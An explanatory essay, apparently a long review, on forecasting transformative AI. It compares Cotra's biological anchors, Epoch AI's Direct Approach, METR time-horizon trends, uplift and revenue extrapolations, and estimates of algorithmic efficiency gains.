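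Finally, the genome anchor still assumes that the model runs at the brain's speed, but with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. It uses horizons of about five years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, though she thought the genome might indicate how much of a normal network's training has to use long tasks.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time through better algorithms | Maximum gain by 2100 |
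|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100x |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x |
| None: all anchors too low | not estimated | 10% | none | none |

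### Combining the anchors

Each anchor gives a wide probability distribution, and the table shows only its median. Before combining the distributions, Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million, and if that much compute could produce a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

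She then took a weighted sum of the distributions, weighting each anchor by the probability that it correctly describes the smallest amount of compute that would work. This is equivalent to picking an anchor at random according to the weights, then drawing a requirement from its distribution. The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements have a combined weight of 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution is close to the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34. The whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

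*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a discussion of David Roodman's review of the report, describes several other ways to combine anchors. If the anchors were separate conditions that AI had to meet, one would take the largest. If they were independent noisy measurements of the same quantity, one would average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging 10^31 and 10^38 in this way gives about 10^34.5, with less uncertainty than either had alone, even though neither anchor supports that value. Cotra's sum is the better choice because her anchors are rival hypotheses, and their disagreement is part of the uncertainty.

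The weights are judgements, and Cotra called them the most subjective part of the exercise. She said most of her critics disputed the weights rather than the anchors. Equal weights would have given a similar median date but quite different odds for the next five or ten years.

She gave a 10% probability to even the evolution anchor being too low, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. She thought 25% was defensible but 50% was not, mainly because machine learning had already done much better than evolution on some tasks. Training AlphaStar took less computation than animals performed in one second of evolution, which would not have been enough to produce a StarCraft player.

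### The discount for better algorithms

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for every anchor except the lifetime anchor, because, she argued, researchers can measure and directly improve their results on image recognition but not those of a transformative model that does not exist yet.

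She also gave each anchor a maximum gain. For the medium-horizon anchor it is 1,000x. A constant halving time of two years would reach that in 20 years, but her model takes longer because progress slows as it nears the maximum. She told Filan she chose the maximums with "basically nothing to go on". The maximums matter less than the rates because they mostly take effect after 2060.

Of the four main inputs to her forecast, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review quotes this because that input turned out to be the main reason her date was too late. With these assumptions, and her forecasts of chip prices and spending, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

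Cotra treated breakthroughs separately from this steady progress. She used "breakthrough" to mean an advance that makes an impossible or astronomically expensive task feasible. In her model, breakthroughs gradually lower the probability assigned to "none of the anchors" from 10% to 3% by 2100. This allows breakthroughs to make AI feasible even if all the anchors are too low, but not to make it need a million times less compute than the anchors imply. Yudkowsky expected something closer to that kind of reduction.

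### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu objected that forecasts based on biology are hard to test because they predict when human-level AI will arrive but nothing before then. Cotra did offer one interim check, estimating that the AI models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with the evidence, but it is hard to say what evidence would have contradicted it.

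Their alternative, the Direct Approach, leaves biology out and works from how hard a model's writing is to tell from a human's. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. The calculation uses a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As N and D grow, L approaches E but never reaches it. L − E measures how far the model's writing departs from human writing.

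Now imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and keeps updating the odds that a machine wrote it. For an ideal judge, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds by L − E on average. Real people miss most of the clues, so the formula includes a slowdown factor:

tokens needed to identify the model ≈ slowdown × evidence required / (L − E)

Reaching 90% confidence takes about 2 units of evidence, if the odds start even. If L − E is 0.01, an ideal judge needs about 200 tokens, and a judge who is 50 times slower needs about 10,000.

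Barnett and Besiroglu call this number of tokens the model's k-performance and use chess to explain why it matters. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program must play at about grandmaster level, since most games end sooner. For transformative AI, their example is scientific papers. If a model could write whole papers that experts with good tools and plenty of time could not tell from real ones, it could presumably also do much of the scientific reasoning.

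Liu points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving L − E doubles the length of text for which a model can pass as human. With the exponents above, doubling the length takes about 90 times as much compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about three million times as much.

This steep relationship makes the method very sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI took the required length from an internal poll, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. In another poll, the estimated slowdown was 53, with a 15% chance that it is below about 10 and a 15% chance that it is above 290. The middle values give a requirement of roughly 10^35 FLOP, but raising the slowdown from 10 to 290 lowers the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges spot a machine. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's range of over 20 orders of magnitude,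 but their own range is not much narrower. Their method does have fewer inputs, and an experiment could measure at least one of them.

The formula can also be checked against less capable models. With a slowdown of 53, a model trained on 10^26 FLOP should pass as human for roughly 900 tokens, which is more than most people type in a five-minute chat. That fits GPT-4.5's success in the 2025 test by Jones and Bergen, but the support is weak because the participants were not trained judges.

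The central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". A system can also be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, as when a program plays superb Go in a style no human would use. AI could therefore become transformative long before it could imitate people perfectly, so the result is an upper bound on the compute requirement. The estimate also assumes that the scaling law holds for many more orders of magnitude, and that a law fitted to internet text applies to science. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound and thinks the paper should have made this more obvious.

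Epoch AI turned the bound into an estimate by moving the whole distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023. It multiplied the distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a bound of 10^35 becomes an estimate of about 10^32. The direction of the adjustment is reasonable, but Epoch AI did not derive the fraction from data. The model then gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. It used much faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, starting from a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in image recognition. Cotra's halving times amount to 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

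*A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about the same approach, gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. These figures overlap the middle of Cotra's distribution. The two methods share few inputs, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, though ranges this wide overlap easily.

### Do the anchors bound the requirement?

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's report as a way of setting limits on AI timelines. He agreed that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on a gigantic scale. But he argued that by 2060 developers could probably afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and would also have had 40 years to find something better. He put the chance of transformative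 AI at about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

The evolution anchor is a sensible guess at a high requirement, because evolution did produce human intelligence, but it isn't a proven maximum. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the estimate and offers an alternative based on thermodynamics. Cotra counted only the computation inside brains, although a rerun of evolution would also need an environment for the animals to live in. She noted herself that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the few neurons. Luck may also have helped human intelligence evolve. Only a planet where intelligence evolved can have people making this estimate, so a typical rerun might need more computation than ours did. On the other hand, evolution was wasteful, so the requirement could be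 lower. Population sizes depended on the food supply, not on what would produce intelligence with the least computation, and survival was a noisy test of ability.

The low end of the estimates can already be tested. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 70 times the lifetime anchor's median. Yet economic growth has not sped up tenfold. People take time to adopt a new technology, so this doesn't quite refute the anchor, but compute requirements below its median now look very unlikely.

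The more heavily weighted anchors will soon be tested in the same way. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecast that the largest run of 2025 would fall short of all six medians, counting compute alone. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030. With ten years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, such a run would be worth about 10^34 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than the short-horizon and genome medians and about a third of the medium-horizon median.

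Cotra's horizon length is the time between feedback during training, not the length of the tasks that the finished model can do. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models can now do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI, but that argument is about task length. Cotra told Filan that she would put more weight on short horizons if models learned long tasks with less compute than her formula predicted. Models that spent most of their training predicting the next token can now work for hours, which is evidence for giving short horizons more weight.

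An upper limit on the compute needed for AGI doesn't tell us the latest date AGI could arrive, because long-horizon training also needs suitable tasks and environments. Karnofsky concedes that these could be very hard to provide.

### Does "enough compute with today's ideas" mean anything definite?

Cotra's estimate of the compute required depends little on the 2020 level of algorithms, although it is supposed to hold algorithms fixed at that level. She agreed with Filan that someone could have made much the same estimate from the brain at any time since about 1950. A forecaster in 1960 would have estimated roughly the same number of FLOP "with today's algorithms", even though the algorithms of 1960 were much worse. Cotra tried to correct for this by comparing 2020 technology with its natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes. She also made the distribution so wide that ten years of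 algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference, which protects the forecast from a moderate error but also makes the estimate less specific to 2020 algorithms.

It is also unclear what counts as a 2020 algorithm. Cotra's definition, like Davidson's, gives researchers two to five years to experiment. They would presumably invent things in that time, and the definition sets no boundary between applying known ideas and doing new research.

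Yudkowsky, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, tests this reasoning by applying it to the past. If algorithms had become 50 times as efficient since the years before deep learning, the old methods with 50 times the compute should be able to reproduce any result of 2021, and hardly anyone believes they could. Alexander replies on Cotra's behalf that her efficiency figures cover normal progress, not changes of paradigm. That is fair, but it means that there is a finite compute requirement "with known algorithms" only if those algorithms keep improving with scale all the way to AGI. The methods of 2000 might not have reached it with any amount of compute. Nobody knows whether the methods of 2020 would, because developers changed their methods as they scaled up, and no one has trained an unmodified 2020 design with 10^27 FLOP.

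The Direct Approach avoids this vagueness by specifying the method, a language model that follows a particular scaling law. But that law also implies a data requirement. The most efficient training run with 10^35 FLOP would use about 5 × 10^18 tokens of text, over ten million times as many as GPT-3 trained on and far more than people have ever written. Even with enough compute, developers could not carry out that run without a new way to produce the data.

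## How do benchmark and productivity trends measure the distance left?

By 2025 forecasters could also estimate the compute requirement from a trend in AI models' performance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that such trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The first milestone it forecasts is an Automated Coder, and it starts from the trend in time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025.

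### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks. Its current set, Time Horizon 1.1, adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the answers. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically times about four skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

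Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the shorter t at which p is 0.8.

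A model's success rate can fall quite slowly as tasks get longer. By Huxiu's figures, GPT-6 Astra completes 80% of tasks that take a person 70 minutes and 50% of tasks that take 12 hours. The odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over about 3.4 doublings of task length, or by only about a third per doubling. On the same curve, Astra would still complete roughly a third of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

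METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures how hard tasks are rather than how long the model works on them, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people in the tests are also new to the task, so a two-hour task is one a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

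| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3x a year. Models released since 2024 have improved faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update shows a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 10x a year. The same article is the source for Astra's working week, which is well above Huxiu's 12 hours. A horizon depends on which tasks are in the test, and the November update used new tasks.

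The pace surprised even people close to the measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, by which time she was working at METR.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a four-month doubling time, that would change when the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months. One untested bias is that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, their fast times would make those tasks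 look too short, and the true trend would be steeper than measured.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task for AI directly and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's successors had this easier range to cross, so part of their rapid progress may be a poor guide to later doublings. Outside that range, difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, as extrapolation requires, but the data cover only tasks that people have attempted or whose length they have estimated.

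### Where the tasks ran out

The latest models soon became too capable for the test to measure precisely. When METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, it acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks these models could not do. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures to fit a curve to, the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress. Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could then tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. In May, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

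Longer tasks are expensive to make, because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, worried in December 2025 that METR would have all but given up making them by 2027. METR has kept going so far, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. The lengths of these tasks are estimates, so the newest part of the trend depends more on judgement than the older part.

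### From a horizon to a compute requirement

The AI Futures Model derives its compute requirement from the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each supply their own inputs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimates were three years of human work for the required horizon and 5.5 months for the doubling time.

A simplified calculation shows how the conversion works. Suppose that today's 80% horizon is one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and effective compute grows 10x a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' rounded rate. A three-year horizon is 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, each doubling corresponds to a 2.9x increase in effective compute. Over 12.6 doublings, that makes the remaining gap about 570,000x, or 5.8 orders of magnitude, which would take 69 months to close at 10x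 a year.

Multiplying 12.6 doublings by 5.5 months gives the same 69 months more simply, but working through compute lets the forecast account for changes in growth, which a straight line plotted against time can't show. If companies can't keep buying chips at the present rate, the compute requirement stays the same and the forecast date becomes later. If AI speeds up research, as the model assumes it will, the date becomes earlier.

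In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one year and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the simplified calculation, a one-year horizon is 11 doublings away, and each doubling now corresponds to a 2.15x increase in effective compute. The remaining gap in effective compute falls to about 4,500x, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the wait falls to 44 months. Of the 25-month reduction, about 16 months come from the faster doubling time and 9 from the lower requirement.

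The full model's forecast moved less than this, mainly because the model lets later doublings come faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median for Lifland, who chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had good evidence for the new doubling times. METR's revised task set showed a faster trend than the original set, and the newest models, including Opus 4.6, had stayed on that faster trend.

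The lower requirement has much weaker support. The stated reason is "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". If a model is more useful than its horizon suggested, that is a reason to think a shorter horizon will be enough. But the required horizon was cut by two thirds on the basis of one person's impression of one model. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or 3.4 years at four months per doubling.

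### Does any finite horizon mean full automation?

Perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, as Lifland and colleagues conceded in August 2026. A model could complete year-long programming tasks and still need a person to decide what to build, or to notice that a specification made no sense.

The model's designers have a partial answer. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some definite date. The horizon would have to pass every finite value before that date, so it must at some point grow faster than exponentially. If, for example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Going from one hour to one working year then takes 27 months, compared with 44 if every doubling took four months. Raising the requirement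 from one year to three adds only about two months.

If the trend bends upward strongly enough, the required horizon hardly matters, and the forecast depends on how strongly the trend bends, which nobody has measured well. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with an ordinary exponential moved his model's date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. The exponential version gave 2030 with a four-month doubling time. METR's 2025 paper compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The argument for an upward bend is about the far end of the trend and gives no reason to expect the bend soon.

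The faster doubling since 2024 could be the start of such a bend, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a more ordinary explanation. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of post-training, which companies began to scale up in 2024 from a very small base. They could multiply the compute used for this stage many times over while it was a small share of their total, but they can't once it is a large share. The post therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, and Kokotajlo leaned towards the same view. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but a doubling time fitted to several years of models would reveal one late, so the question is still open.

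### Are the benchmarks narrower than jobs?

METR's original tasks can be scored by a program, unlike a good deal of the work in most jobs. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole. It also found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

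Developers may also train for the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 samples between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models in 2025. These were mostly cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning engineering, and the post noted that OpenAI had openly worked on both skills. It doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. Companies have good commercial reasons to want these skills, but a horizon measured on them can still grow faster than general ability.

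The new tasks of November 2026 test this more directly. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, which is part of its staff's work, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two strongest roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index but scored 17 points apart on these tasks, so even the ranking of models on a benchmark may not match their ranking on real work.

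Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons derived from benchmark scores with figures that companies have published about their own researchers' use of AI, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 would put real work five doublings behind the benchmark trend, a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam thinks the factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the four-month doubling time would also be too short for real work, and the delay would be longer than 20 months.

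There are reasons not to take the factor of 33 literally. Naam inferred these models' horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements. People also give AI agents some tasks that nobody could complete, whereas test designers remove such tasks. Requiring a horizon of a year already leaves a wide margin for untidy work, since few tasks in a programmer's job take that long, though nobody has shown that the margin is the right size.

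### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would prefer to extrapolate the coding uplift that engineers get from AI, but the data didn't exist. In August 2026 he, Lifland and Brendan Halstead added uplift to the model anyway, along with revenue, as alternatives to the time horizon. Each of these three anchors gives its own compute requirement, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give it.

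For uplift, the forecaster enters today's speed-up and how fast it is growing. The model already contains an account of how human and AI labour combine in coding, and those two numbers determine at what level of effective compute AI could do all of the coding alone. Lifland and colleagues also offer a simpler version with three inputs, which gives similar results. It extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x at present, 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one:

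doublings needed = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = log2(19) ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The revenue anchor relates the annual revenue of the leading AI company to the capability of its models. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then uses this relation to estimate the matching capability score. Revenue is easy to measure and shows that customers find real uses for AI. But it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company sets aside for customers, and nobody has a good argument for any particular revenue threshold.

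The forecasters give uplift the most weight, mainly because its target is clearer. Kokotajlo set the target for an Automated Coder at 20x, while the full model implies about 32x in the median case, but this difference shifts the forecast by only three and a half months. Changing the required horizon from one month to 100 years shifted it by more than three years. The forecasters also think that uplift minus one stays closer to exponential as effective compute grows, so an upward bend matters less. Uplift also largely avoids the objection about narrow benchmarks, because it concerns engineers' actual work.

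All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift parameters.

### How fast does AI make programmers work?

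The weak point of the uplift method is its estimate of today's uplift, which has been hard to measure. The highest estimates come from self-reports. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4x on average, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. METR's randomised trials are the best check on such self-reports, because they compare how long developers take with and without AI.

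In the first trial, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that the developers systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. The slowdown also complicates the extrapolation, because uplift minus one is negative when AI slows people down and so has no doubling time. For these developers, the exponential could have begun only after early 2025.

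A follow-up trial did find a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) accepts that newer models make developers materially faster but calls the trial method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help a lot. Others now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output. Both problems get worse as AI improves. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04x as a lower bound and settles on 2x, which is between the trial and survey results.

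With the other two inputs unchanged, the choice of starting point moves the date by more than two and a half years:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings to 20x | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | low end of METR's follow-up trial | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | high end of METR's follow-up trial | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's employee survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

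The method doesn't require knowing which time horizon amounts to full automation, which no study can settle in advance, but it starts from an uncertain estimate of today's uplift. This is probably an improvement, since better studies could measure that uplift.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but reply that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias were growing. Taken literally, the surveys imply that uplift minus one rose twelvefold in seven months, a doubling every two months. Allowing for an unusually strong model at the end of that period lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Their reasoning about the bias is valid, but the bias may well have grown. Enthusiasm for AI tools rose quickly over those months,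 and someone who runs five agents at once can easily mistake activity for output.

The self-reports have since risen again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. The April figure was 4x, so uplift minus one has grown from 3 to 11. That is 1.9 doublings in about seven months, which is faster than Kokotajlo assumed. If 12x were correct, less than one doubling would remain, and the simple model would give an Automated Coder by about March 2027.

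Cotra estimates a similar figure, roughly 10x, without relying on what the staff say about themselves. She starts from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at the company has been about twice as fast as before, and works out how much extra labour that would take. Her figure is very uncertain and covers research work as a whole, while the model's 20x threshold is for coding alone. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence for METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted it.

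## How fast do better algorithms cut the compute requirement?

A forecaster who has estimated a compute requirement from the brain, a scaling law or a trend in time horizon still needs to know how fast better algorithms reduce it. Cotra's usual halving times of two to three years amount to a gain of 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Nearly all later estimates are higher, but they vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year, and a few measurements fall below it. Over five years, 3x a year compounds to a factor of about 240, and 60x a year to almost 800 million.

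### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct method is to pick an old result and find out how little compute now reproduces it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later designs, mostly from public code and with little tuning, and recorded when each one matched AlexNet:

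training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

The best design of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much computation per pass, so the total computation fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7x a year, and it is the rate Cotra started from. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original pace would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

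Even this measurement depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes, but it had reached almost the same accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) more smoothly than the public code did, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Such choices change the yearly rate only modestly because the comparison covers seven years. A 30x gain still works out to 1.6x a year.

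The choice of task may matter more. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in Go, machine translation and the video game Dota. Epoch AI later returned to image recognition with a statistical model, in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it found that the compute requirement halved every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or fell 2.5x a year.

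For language models, the closest equivalent is a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a model about the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. They must document every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the records as a stand-in for progress on GPT-2-style models since 2019 and estimates a gain of about 1.6x a year, or 30x in total.

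The competition fixes the training data, so this figure leaves out any gain from better data. Including better data and better use of it raises the total to roughly 300x, or 2.2x a year. The gain from data is much less certain because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Some of the contestants' tricks work only at this model size, and the competition can't detect improvements that matter mainly in large training runs.

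### Finding the cheapest model at each level

Retraining today's largest models is too expensive for most researchers, but they can compare models that companies have already trained. For a given capability level, they find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. They then fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute required.

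*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this method to models released from 2023 to 2025. The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, and the capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. On the median line, the compute requirement falls 16x a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement gives nearly 60x, which means the requirement halves every two months.

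As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute requirement falls about 40x a year. The comparison is cleaner than most because one company made both models, but part of the newer model's advantage comes from reasoning at length before it answers, and the training figure doesn't include the compute used for that.

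*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar analysis as a check on its main method. It groups models into narrow bands of capability and measures how fast the compute needed for each band fell. The median reduction is 10x a year, but the estimates for individual bands range from 2x to 400x. Two overlapping bands, whose edges differ by only a tenth of a unit on the paper's capability scale, give 300x and 10x. The true rate can't plausibly change that much between such similar models, so the estimates are very noisy.

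### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model can use all the models in a dataset, not only the cheapest at each level. It tries to separate the part of the improvement that came from compute from the part that came with time. The standard study of this kind is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere published in 2024. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their equation, as Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets it out, is a scaling law like the one in the Direct Approach with two additions:

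L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

L is still the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training data. The new terms q_N and q_D represent how well a model uses its weights and its data, and the equation assumes that both grow exponentially with the calendar year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7x a year. This is the source of the "3x a year" in many forecasts. The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. According to Epoch AI, the interval widens to 1.5x to 64x a year with updated data.

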